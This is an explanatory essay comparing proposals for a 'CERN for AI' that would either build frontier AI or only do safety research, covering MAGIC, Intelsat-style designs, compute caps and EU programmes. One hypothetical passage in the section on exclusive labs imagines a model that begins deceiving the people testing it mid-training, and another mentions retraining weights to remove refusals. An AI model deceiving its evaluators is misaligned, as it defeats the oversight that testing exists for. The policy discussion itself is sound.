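# Should a "CERN for AI" build frontier AI or only do safety research?

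## What would a "CERN for AI" be?

A "CERN for AI" is a proposed international institution for artificial intelligence, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Researchers, campaigners, company heads and governments have called for one since 2017, but they have meant different things by it. Some want a laboratory that would train frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). Others want a body that would study and test such systems without ever training one itself. Supporting a "CERN for AI" therefore doesn't necessarily mean supporting public funding to build frontier AI.

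The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used the label "CERN for AI". It found four separate ideas behind them: a publicly funded counterweight to the commercial labs, an international institute that tests models, a way to keep Europe competitive in computing power, and a joint project to build frontier models. The computing-power idea need not involve an AI laboratory, since a government can buy chips and let researchers use them. When GCSP, a security-policy centre also in Geneva, announced a debate on the subject, it asked whether the institution would be one central facility, a network of sites or just a common fund, and which countries would belong.

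### How far the comparison with CERN goes

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954, and it has had 25 members since Slovenia joined in 2025. They contribute well over a billion Swiss francs a year in total, roughly in proportion to national income. The money pays for shared machines that no member would build alone. The largest is the Large Hadron Collider, a ring 27 kilometres around in which physicists smash protons together. Thousands of scientists from universities around the world work on its data. CERN's founding treaty bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them available.

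The treaty took about four and a half years, from a speech in Lausanne in December 1949 to full ratification. In an informal online history, Konrad Seifert gives much of the credit to the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, who persuaded governments one by one, and to the American Isidor Rabi, who proposed the idea to UNESCO in June 1950. Seifert also thinks Washington supported the project partly because a big European laboratory with accelerators and no test reactors would advance physics while slowing the spread of nuclear weapons. He calls his account a patchwork of inferences, so this motive is a guess, but if it is right, the absence of test reactors was part of CERN's appeal to its most powerful backer.

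The comparison with CERN is strongest on cost. Chatham House describes CERN as a way to pool expertise and resources on a scale beyond any single country's means, and frontier AI also needs very large machines. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips in one large data centre. Universities and most states can't afford that.

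The analogy with CERN fails on competition. CERN has never had to worry that a company would discover the next particle first and sell it, but frontier AI already has several rich developers. Any joint institution would have to choose between outlawing their frontier work, competing with it, and leaving development to them while studying what they build.

Publication is the other weak point. Reading a CERN paper doesn't give anyone a collider, so the laboratory can publish openly without compromising security. But a finished AI model is a computer file that anyone with a copy has in full, and a detailed paper on how to train one makes the work easier for the next developer. A lab that built frontier AI and kept CERN's publication rule would give away its most dangerous product along with its most useful ones.

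There is also the matter of speed. Four and a half years before December 2026, ChatGPT did not exist.

### Gary Marcus, from research to governance

The phrase goes back to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI entrepreneur. According to GCSP, he first proposed the idea publicly at the AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2017. That July, he argued in a *New York Times* opinion piece (reprinted in Asharq Al-Awsat) that AI was not good enough, since no machine could read as reliably as a sixth grader. He doubted that existing labs would build one. University labs were too small, because machine reading requires a system that parses sentences, connects them to other knowledge and infers what the writer left out, and each of those problems could occupy a lab for a lifetime. Google and Facebook had the resources but spent them on narrow problems such as placing advertisements. He considered OpenAI,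 with about 50 staff, tiny compared with CERN. He wanted an international mission to teach machines to read, with the result as a public good.

That was a plan to make AI more capable. Its premise did not last, because companies seeking profit taught machines to read. They used deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on masses of data and which Marcus had judged inadequate without a new paradigm.

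In 2021, Marcus was still talking about what AI might learn from particle physics, in Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*. But by the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, he and Reuel were worried about cybercrime and a flood of misinformation. In *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, they called for a neutral, non-profit agency in which governments, companies and academics would work out rules and technical fixes. In May, Marcus told the US Senate, in testimony that TIME printed, that the world might ultimately need "something like CERN, global, international, and neutral, but focused on AI safety". He also wanted independent scientists to examine AI systems before their release, much as drugs go through clinical trials before they are sold.

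Marcus's new request was received better than his 2017 proposal, which, he recalled in *Two models of AI oversight*, had met with relatively little response. Before the Senate hearing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Marcus that he liked the idea of an international agency, and he then said so to the senators.

In October 2023 Marcus called for a "CERN for AI safety" and argued that much of his 2017 reasoning still applied. Some problems, he said, are too complex for any one lab and not profitable enough for the big companies. (He remembered the 2017 plan as being about medicine, but the article mentions medicine only as something that better AI might later help with.) The argument fits safety better than it fit machine reading, because companies turned out to have strong commercial reasons to build machines that read, and they have less reason to pay for safety work that mostly benefits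 other people. They do pay for some, but Marcus argued in 2023 that their combined efforts hadn't yielded much, since nobody could guarantee that a chatbot would stick to facts or that users couldn't get past its restrictions.

So the man who started the discussion has stood on both sides of the question of whether a CERN for AI should build.

### Three designs

Most proposals come close to one of three designs, which differ in whether the institution builds frontier AI and whether anyone else still may.

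An exclusive lab is an international laboratory that builds frontier AI while the law forbids anyone else from doing so. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a campaigning organisation, proposed a scheme that would bring frontier training runs together in one facility. A separate agency would handle monitoring, and only countries that signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices could import AI chips in bulk. The proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would also be an exclusive lab. In this design the ban matters at least as much as the laboratory, because without it the joint project would only add another competitor.

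A public lab is a government-funded laboratory that builds frontier AI while companies continue to build their own. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues propose one for Europe. Supporters of this design usually base their case on who owns and controls the technology, and safety is one of several aims.

A safety-only body researches or tests the safety of AI but does not build frontier systems. It may still train small models for experiments, and it needs access to the large models that companies make. At least the research half of Marcus's later proposals fits this description.

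Some proposals could fit more than one of these categories. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, describes an effort that would pool the resources of many countries and companies into a single civilian project, possibly spread over several sites. If the leading companies all joined, the project would have almost no competitors and would look like an exclusive lab formed by merger. If they stayed out, it would be a public lab with a large budget. Brundage says he isn't sure it is the right plan overall.

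Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is even harder to classify. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces an exchange at Davos in January 2026 in which an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other major company were willing. He replied, "I think so," and described an old hope that developers would collaborate scientifically, in an international equivalent of CERN, as AGI came near. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. A joint effort that begins with everyone else stopping sounds more like an exclusive lab than a public one, though he was answering a hypothetical question on stage.

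An early paper, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), separated building AI from safety work by describing two institutions. A Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private partnership, would develop advanced AI and spread access to it. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and model access to work on reducing risks. The paper cited CERN as a precedent for the Safety Project, and bodies such as Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, as precedents for the Collaborative. But CERN builds the biggest machine in its field, so it could just as easily be a precedent for the Collaborative.

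Sastry and colleagues list four things governments could do by steering who gets computing power: favour beneficial kinds of AI, spread AI development more evenly within and between countries, change the overall pace of progress, or collaborate on a "joint AI megaproject". The megaproject is really a means to any of the other three aims, though it could not easily serve all of them at once. For example, a lab set up to slow frontier AI development would be poorly suited to helping more countries build frontier AI of their own. Sastry and colleagues disagree a good deal among themselves about which of the four options would be desirable.

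### Compute, weights and the limits on them

Arguments about all three designs depend on a few technical facts. Developers build an AI model using data, algorithms and compute (the computing power used to train or run it). During training, chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, until its output improves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing to help with weapons. Some models have open weights, which means the developer has published the weights for anyone to download and can't take them back.

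Developers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates this by multiplying six by the number of weights and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For a model with a trillion weights trained on ten trillion tokens, that gives 6 × 10¹² × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute cap is a legal limit on the FLOP that anyone may use to train one model. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a similar threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, but it triggers extra duties instead of banning larger models.

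Compute attracts regulators because it is physical. Sastry and colleagues point out that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, whereas chips can be counted, only a few firms can make them, and the data centres that hold them use a great deal of power. An exclusive lab is conceivable only because of these properties. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that a specialised model can be dangerous with little compute, and that central control of chips concentrates power in whoever exercises it. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Better algorithms account for some of that fall, so a fixed cap on compute will allow more capable models every year.

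Proliferation is the spread of dangerous models, or of the knowledge needed to build them, to more actors. It can happen when weights are stolen or published, or when people learn the methods in one place and take them to another. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, especially whether it has dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a pathogen. Evaluations are the core of most safety-only proposals. A lab that builds frontier models also needs them, and must decide whether to evaluate its own models.

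### What exists in late 2026

No lab has the exclusive right to build frontier AI, and companies build the most capable systems. Governments run national AI safety institutes. Some of these cooperate in a network, but the institutes have no common laboratory.

Several projects have borrowed CERN's name or example. Switzerland launched ICAIN, the International Computation and AI Network, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes as a decentralised network through which partners share compute, data and talent. It has no frontier model at its centre. The European Union has used the analogy for InvestAI, its public AI investment programme, but CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, rejects the comparison. In Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, CAIRNE attributes CERN's success to features including a founding treaty, purely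 public money, and independence from industry and from any single government or institution. It finds no "CERN model" in any of the Commission's initiatives. CAIRNE is hardly neutral, since it was already campaigning for its own version in 2018 under its earlier name, CLAIRE, as CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* page records. Still, a spending programme directed by the Commission lacks the independence CERN gets from its treaty.

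CERN itself has now partnered with an AI developer, which is bound to add to the confusion. On 15 October 2026 it announced a statement of intent with Mistral, a French company that makes open-weight models. They plan a "Large Physics Model" that will learn from billions of simulated proton collisions and help physicists reconstruct real ones, identify particles and assess designs for future detectors. The model is a scientific instrument for the collider, and the partners hope the approach will later be useful in other sciences.

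## Should one international lab have the sole right to build frontier AI?

The case for an exclusive lab is that a developer without rivals can pause without being overtaken. Suppose a company finds, halfway through a training run, that its model has begun to deceive the people testing it. If competitors are a few months behind, the company would lose its lead by pausing and protect nobody, because one of them would soon train something similar. Each competitor would have the same reason not to pause. A lab with the sole right to train such models would lose only time. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill writes that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable once AI progress starts to run away.

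The argument assumes that a lab able to stop would choose to. But an international lab's members would have spent enormous sums and would want results, which would give it a reason to continue. It would also have no competitor whose different methods might expose its mistakes. Giving one lab the sole right to build frontier AI would remove the pressure from rivals, but the lab's own rules would have to deal with the remaining pressures.

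### MAGIC

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, set out the best-known proposal for giving one lab this right. They think a model may gain dangerous abilities during training, so evaluating it once it is finished is too late, and somebody has to watch the training and be able to abort it. They conclude that this requires one central facility and a ban on advanced AI development everywhere else.

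MAGIC would be exclusive, focused on safety, highly secure and collectively run. To make it exclusive, member states would order cloud-computing companies to block training runs above a set size, and would check on one another. Later they would keep a directory of AI chips and refuse to export chips, blueprints or chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out. For security, the lab would keep its sensitive systems off the internet, monitor its scientists' private lives and threaten leakers with prison. Any country could join by treaty and share in the benefits, starting with specialised systems for problems such as curing cancer.

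The ban would work through two compute thresholds. A company whose training run passed the lower one, the "Frontier Threshold", would have to report it and submit to audits by its own government. The law would forbid runs above the higher one, the "Horizon Threshold", by default. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest capping training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP for everyone but MAGIC. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), written for the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023, proposes the same cap and a similar pair of thresholds. For runs between the two thresholds, companies would have to show that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. Miotti also wants a "kill switch" that would let governments quickly halt a training run or withdraw a model, with regular drills, such as taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

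MAGIC's researchers would start from models at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and look for provably safe designs with the same capabilities. They would slowly build more capable models only after finding such a design. If they couldn't prove a design safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Nobody knew how to prove that a model this capable is safe in 2023, and nobody does now, so if MAGIC kept to this rule, it might spend years doing only safety research while holding the sole right to build frontier AI.

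Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence that safer designs exist, and they expect such designs to lose to ordinary ones in open competition. They also concede that several independent research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one. Because wide membership makes secrets harder to keep, they would include many countries in the ban but allow only a few people to take part in the research. They don't address whether their proposal is politically possible.

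That last omission has mattered most. Later surveys such as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cite MAGIC, but no government has adopted it. Miotti points to evidence of public support, including a 2023 poll for his organisation, ControlAI, in which 78% of British respondents backed a "global watchdog" for powerful AI. But a watchdog inspects other people's work, and people can want one without wanting a world monopoly.

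### What the cap would forbid

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 20 times MAGIC's proposed cap. The cap was therefore well below the 2023 frontier. GPT-4 could have stayed in use, but no company would have been allowed to train another model that large.

Keeping the cap effective is harder than setting it. In Ho and colleagues' figure, the cost of a given ability falls tenfold every two years. If the compute needed fell as fast, it would fall about 32-fold in three years, and the cap would have to drop from 10²⁴ to about 3 × 10²² FLOP by late 2026 to bar the same abilities. This is probably too steep, since some of the fall in cost comes from cheaper chips. If algorithms account for only half of the fall on a log scale, the cap would have to drop about sixfold.

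A lower cap would require inspectors to find much smaller clusters of chips. If an Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, reaching the original cap in a month would take roughly 1,000 of them, a purchase large enough to notice. After a 32-fold cut, it would take about 30, which fit in four servers. Hausenloy and colleagues foresaw that the threshold would have to come down and that compute might eventually stop being a usable measure. They also hoped cloud companies could enforce the ban with records they already keep, but those records don't cover people who train on their own servers.

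A defender could reply that a ban no longer needs to cover the abilities of 2023, because companies have since trained far larger models and some have published the weights. On this view, a ban should start from today's frontier, where training still takes huge data centres that inspectors can see. MacAskill's draft treaty does something like this with a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, which is a thousand times MAGIC's threshold and 50 times the compute used to train GPT-4. A higher threshold is easier to police, but it only works if everything below it is tolerable, and more dangerous abilities will become possible below it as algorithms improve.

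### Banning first and building later

*A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's 2024 plan, puts the ban well before the lab. National laws would first prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI vastly more capable than people, for 20 years. International institutions would then keep rivalry between states from undoing the ban. The emphasis would move to the science of building powerful AI under human control only after that. Its lab, GUARD, is one part of a much longer plan, whereas the MAGIC proposal centres on its lab, where researchers would start experimenting on GPT-4-level systems at once.

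Readers who commented on the plan's announcement criticised the ban. One argued that monitoring large data centres would not stop algorithms from improving. Another thought that a rule against AIs improving other AIs would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. The planners answered that the rule covered only systems "found" by mathematical optimisation, but a reader pointed out that this describes ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system.

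Others want the ban without a joint project to build frontier AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people have worked out how to manage its dangers. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, describes a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict some research. He acknowledges that compliance would be hard to verify, partly because dangerous AI work can be difficult to tell from harmless work.

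These proposals expose a gap in the case for an exclusive lab. If the major powers can enforce a ban, they can already pause, with or without a joint lab. If they can't, the lab will have rivals and won't be free to stop. The lab mainly adds a reason to sign, because a country that gives up its own frontier AI gets a share in the lab's. That may be the only offer a government would accept. The lab also gives researchers somewhere to work on advanced systems while the ban lasts.

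### Intelsat and the American majority

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research group Forethought, takes as its model the international organisation that owned and ran the first global system of communications satellites. According to the paper, the United States could have built the system alone but wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and in 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members put in capital and received a return. The US began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%. On fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of other members with 12.5% of the votes, which meant at least some Europeans. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

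The system reached every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The interim agreements took only two years to negotiate, partly because the founders put off the hard questions. In the permanent agreements of 1973, the US accepted a 40% cap on its share of the votes.

Forethought prefers this precedent to CERN because AGI, like satellite communications, will be mainly commercial. It admits that AGI has much more military importance than satellite communications did, and that governments built much of the early satellite technology, whereas companies build AI. The US also depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, particularly on the Netherlands for ASML's chip-making machines and on Taiwan for TSMC's chips.

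MacAskill's 2026 design, "Intelsat for AGI", would have nine founders: the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build it, and members would agree not to train frontier models of their own. The US would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, roughly those that keep to the limits and don't attack members. The last 23% would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

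A simple majority would settle most questions. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. How much the US could do alone depends on whose shares count in the total.

| Shares that count as votes | US share of votes | Could the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52% | No |
| All except the 23% for sale, if companies and individuals buy all of it | 67.5% | Yes, barely |
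| The founders' shares only | 77.6% | Yes |

Under every assumption, the US can decide ordinary matters alone and block any major decision. If all shares count, it can't pass a major decision without help, and even with all eight other founders it would have 67%, a third of a point more than the two-thirds required. But if non-voting investors buy the shares for sale and their shares are left out of the total, the founders' test becomes the only real check on a major decision, and any four other founders could use it to stop the US. MacAskill includes that test in his main proposal but not in the draft treaty in his appendix, so a government that signed the draft as written could find it had joined a project the US controls.

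There are also physical checks: half the computing power would sit outside the US, leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and nobody could decrypt the model weights without two-thirds of the founders. These checks matter because of a gap in the voting rules. MacAskill's list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model and what values to give it, but not when to start or halt a training run. A two-thirds vote would set the general policy on scaling up, but within that policy the US government would apparently decide when to stop, and being able to stop is the reason for having no rivals.

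Intelsat's history is also less reassuring than it first appears. America's partners accepted a weak position in 1964 because they expected a stronger one later, and they got it. MacAskill's permanent agreement could come as late as five years after AGI or 2045, whichever is sooner. By then the country that controlled the first AGI might not need to bargain with anyone. Forethought itself lists it as an open question whether members could enforce commitments against a partner with a decisive advantage.

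### Merging the leaders

Brundage would build up to a single dominant project in stages rather than start with a ban. Companies and countries would first work together on chips and data centres secure enough to withstand attacks by the most capable states. They would then pool their safety research and agree on how much risk to accept. Next, they would join forces to scale AI well beyond human intelligence, and finally they would distribute the results, often as weaker versions of the best model. Participants could build trust in small steps. For example, one company could commit 1% of its compute, a second could do the same, and the first could then go to 3%.

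His project would rely on a large lead to give it time to pause. In theory, outsiders could not catch up even if they cut every corner. He admits that the pause could last only so long, since a strong enough outsider would eventually close the gap. He also grants that the project might fail like the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. One difference he sees is that AI began in companies, while atomic weapons began in a military programme.

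Hassabis seems to have something similar in mind. In the Davos exchange that New Savanna reproduces, he wanted the best minds to "do the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way", with philosophers, economists and social scientists involved. In 2023 he spoke of a CERN for AI safety research, which wouldn't need to build anything, but the final steps to AGI involve building it. He also made worldwide agreement a condition, at least on minimum standards, saying that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees". He called international cooperation "a little bit tricky at the moment". In July 2026 he proposed a standards body.

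### Would an exclusive lab slow AI down?

MAGIC would slow AI down if it worked. Its cap would have immediately banned the largest commercial training runs, and its researchers could not build more capable systems than those that already exist without a proof of safety. The main danger is that companies that saw a ban coming would have a strong incentive to finish their biggest runs first, and they could have years to do it. Even Intelsat took two years to negotiate, with one dominant partner pushing for a quick agreement.

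MacAskill's project would probably speed up AI development. He wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, to put the project decisively ahead. Governments would help by ordering chips years in advance, commissioning power plants and waiving environmental rules. He acknowledges that this would bring AGI sooner, but says he would gladly accept that in exchange for more control over its development, including the ability to stop and restart it. Brundage also expects progress to accelerate once his project starts to scale up, because it would pool compute and trade secrets that companies now keep separate.

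That trade is only good if the lead is real and the project uses it. A project that reaches dangerous abilities two years early and then pauses for one year has lost more time than it gained, unless the pause comes when researchers can learn much more from it. MacAskill wants a decisive lead because it would give the project more room to go slowly at crucial points. That's plausible, but it depends on the judgement of whoever holds 52% of the equity. And if China stays out and keeps going, the project may never pause. MacAskill acknowledges that his plan is less likely to include China than a UN-led project would be, and that this could lead to racing or even war. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership easier, but it's hard to see China accepting a minority share in an AGI monopoly that the US largely controls.

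The effect on proliferation is also mixed. With one lab, there would be fewer copies of the most dangerous weights to guard, and a government can impose security that few companies would choose. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company could yet reliably keep out cybercrime syndicates or disloyal insiders. But a multinational staff gives spies more ways in. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist on the Manhattan Project who passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Safety research could also leak. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller model, devised to make AI easier to control, would make the largest models more powerful if it got out. Brundage suggests dividing technical secrets among teams to limit what any one defector can take, but worries that too much division would make it impossible for outsiders to trust the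 project.

### National, allied and shareholder projects

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Two years later, private companies still train the leading American models. Belfield had already given the main objections to such a programme in September 2024. He argued that other states would fear Washington meant to use AGI against them, and might respond by racing, sabotage or threats of war. A secret national programme could also help a government undermine democracy at home. He considered nationalisation very unlikely anyway, because buying out the companies would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would meet fierce legal and political resistance.

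Belfield instead proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the companies, modelled on the programme that built the F-35 fighter, which he notes is notorious for delays and cost overruns. It would begin with one pilot training run and grow if that went well. Eventually it could absorb the remaining private and national projects, with chip makers selling their best chips only to the partnership. It would then be the only frontier lab within the alliance. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

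Allies would have less formal power than under MacAskill's plan. Belfield expects Washington to consult them and then decide. They could complain or leave, and the threat of leaving would give them some influence while the US needed Dutch chipmaking machines and East Asian chips. He rules out a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable, so his partnership couldn't stop a race, though it might win.

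The philosopher Nick Bostrom would leave AGI to one or more companies, with shares open to investors around the world, including foreign governments, under rules set by the host country. He calls this open global investment. *Open Global Investment Comparisons and Critique* reports his argument that this would favour the wealthy but be less unequal than a project in which only the US had a stake, and that wider ownership would give others less reason to undermine the companies' work. The same comparison, which mixes Bostrom's opinions with its writers' own, rates existing players' openness to a CERN, Intelsat or Manhattan Project for AGI as low, to Bostrom's plan with a single company as medium, and to his plan with several as medium-high. The version with several companies is easier to accept because it leaves the competitors in place, but a company that saw something alarming halfway through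 a training run would still have to worry about the others.

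## Should governments fund a lab that builds frontier AI alongside the companies?

A public lab would also leave every competitor in place, so it wouldn't have the freedom to pause that makes an exclusive lab attractive. Its supporters have other reasons for wanting one. They don't want a few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, to own a technology that hospitals, schools and armies will depend on. They want scientists and smaller countries to have models whose inner workings they can study, because companies often sell only access to models on their own servers. Some hope a lab without shareholders would try safer designs that companies have little reason to pursue.

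Governments can meet some of these aims without a frontier lab. They could pay for computing time for biologists who can't afford it. A ministry that worries about relying on an American company can run an open-weight model on its own machines, if it accepts being some months behind. The case for building a frontier lab is strongest for testing new designs, because finding out whether a design works at scale requires training a large model.

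Pierre Baldi (2024), a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, argues for a giant computing centre where permanent staff and thousands of academic laboratories would build the most powerful AI systems and study their safety. He would like democracies to share the cost but accepts that security concerns might favour a purely American project. An American project would help American academics but would not make Europe more independent, so a government should know which of these aims it is funding.

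### LAION's petition

LAION is a German non-profit that compiles open datasets, including some used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models. A week later LAION responded by calling for faster public research. Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research*, urged the EU, the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and other willing countries to build a publicly funded supercomputing centre with at least 100,000 of the best AI chips. According to Heise's *Open-source AI*, the aim was to produce open replicas of models as powerful as GPT-4 as quickly as possible.

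This was a very large machine for 2023. If its chips were H100s, it could perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second and repeat GPT-4's training run in about six days. LAION estimated the cost at about $5 billion in undated slides. But by 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI had switched on a 100,000-chip cluster. Even if governments had agreed to LAION's plan immediately, they would have struggled to finish the machine before xAI caught up.

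Schuhmann and colleagues thought that slowing research would make AI less safe, because companies and states would continue in secret while public researchers lost the ability to examine what was being built. They argued that opening models and training data would let many more people look for flaws. For high-risk work, they proposed safety labs with graded security levels like those in biology. Open release conflicts with that comparison, though, because a high-containment laboratory publishes papers about a virus but keeps the virus locked up. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is more like mailing out samples of the virus.

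The petition's proposal also required a lot of trust in the people running the machine. Schuhmann told the start-up news site Sifted that politicians and scientists should elect a board, "without years of bureaucracy", to decide quickly who got computing time. Applicants would have to pass "basic security checks", which seem inadequate for a machine that could train GPT-4 in a week.

openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), the page that hosted the petition, records 3,627 signatures and notes that the organiser never submitted it.

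### Buying access or building models

Ho and colleagues left open whether their Frontier AI Collaborative would develop models itself or pay existing companies for access and fund work that the market neglects. Their template for the second option is Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for poor countries and helps fund new vaccines by promising in advance to buy them. An AI equivalent might commission a model that works well in languages with few paying customers, then charge each country what it could afford. A Collaborative that only bought models would be cheaper and faster to set up than a public lab, but it would still depend on the companies.

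The Collaborative could also reward countries that accepted stricter regulation or limits on military AI by letting them use its models. The exclusive-lab designs include a similar bargain, but members would have to give up building frontier AI, which is a much bigger concession. Ho and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that a neutral group with its own advanced AI might calm a race between great powers, because falling behind would be less disastrous. Members could also use the models for defence, for example to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure before attackers had AI that could find them.

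A model good at finding security flaws is also good at exploiting them, so the more widely the Collaborative shared such dual-use technology, the more it would contribute to proliferation. Ho and colleagues suggest strict control of the weights, and either excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends or requiring every member to agree to the safety rules first. But the excluded states would probably include some of those whose rivalry makes a race dangerous, and the Collaborative would do less to calm the race without them.

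They say it is unclear whether the whole arrangement is viable. They also doubt that it would be an especially good way to help poor countries, where lack of infrastructure and training is a more basic obstacle than lack of access.

### Europe's designs

Europeans have been working on versions of this idea for eight years. When CAIRNE, then called CLAIRE, started in 2018, it proposed a network of AI centres around a central hub with shared computing on the scale of Google's. Its founders feared that Europe was losing talent and falling behind the United States and China. They wrote before ChatGPT, when few people expected the price of a single training run to become the main barrier.

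In its first plan, from 2024, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, budgeted €30–35 billion over three years for a lab able to compete by 2026. In it, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues estimated that the lab would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips, on no more than five campuses. Their detailed estimate comes to €31.5 billion: €13 billion for the superchips, €5 billion for the connections between them, €6.5 billion for buildings and cooling, €4.5 billion for staff, €1.5 billion for energy and €1 billion for other running costs. The staff budget assumes 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year, far above what European universities pay.

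Juijn and colleagues want this lab to run between three and ten research programmes at once, all aimed at trustworthy AI, rather than copy the American companies, which have more experience and better infrastructure. They think those companies imitate one another and neglect riskier approaches. One programme might combine neural networks with explicit logical rules. Another could try to prove mathematically that a system stays within set limits, and a third could study what happens inside a model, a field called mechanistic interpretability. The lab could still train large models of the usual kind, as components of these systems and for their commercial value.

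This is the best argument for a public lab, but it is hard to reconcile with the hardware budget. Splitting 200,000 superchips equally among three to ten programmes would give each between 20,000 and 67,000. Juijn and colleagues estimated in 2024 that 40,000 on one campus could match the training runs that leading companies were then preparing. That number was reasonable at the time, but companies have kept expanding, and a company can devote most of its chips to one model.

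The plan would also give Europe less independence than promised. Juijn and colleagues warn against renting chips from foreign cloud companies because Europe would then depend on them. Yet their lab would buy its chips, its most important component, from Nvidia, an American company whose exports the US government regulates. Owning chips is still safer than renting them, since a foreign supplier can't easily take back hardware in a European building. But the lab would depend on that supplier again whenever it needed the next generation of chips.

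*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed design for the institution. Its research structure is modelled on ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA, rather than CERN. ARPA gives programme directors money and wide freedom to pursue a goal. The lab's directors would work with universities and companies, while in-house teams would handle work that needed security or close collaboration. The first members would be EU and European Economic Area countries, plus trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Member governments would keep ultimate control, with advice from one expert board on the lab's mission and another on scaling and deployment.

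They favour setting up the lab as a Joint Undertaking, an EU body that can bring in private partners. This would probably be quicker to create than a treaty organisation, but it would lack the treaty and the purely public money that CAIRNE admires in CERN. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* also describes a shareholder system that would pay members dividends from commercial models. Finance ministries might like that, but it would bring back some of the commercial pressure the lab is meant to escape.

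### What the European Commission has funded

In her 2024 political guidelines, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would propose a European AI Research Council to pool resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN". The Commission has since set up several programmes, none of which is a frontier lab.

RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is the closest to her original proposal. The Commission launched a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million, about 0.3% of the budget the Centre for Future Generations proposed. RAISE is a virtual institute that coordinates computing, data and research funding, mainly to help scientists use AI, with a smaller strand of research on AI itself.

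The AI gigafactories are much larger. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and the Commission later settled on up to five. Private investors would pay most of the cost. The programme had drawn 76 expressions of interest by June 2025. In January 2026 EU governments changed the rules of EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing programme, so that it could support the sites. The Frontier AI Initiative, part of a Commission strategy of October 2025, comes closest to building models, since it lets European developers compete for time on public supercomputers to train large open models.

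| Programme | Money | What it provides | Would it train frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
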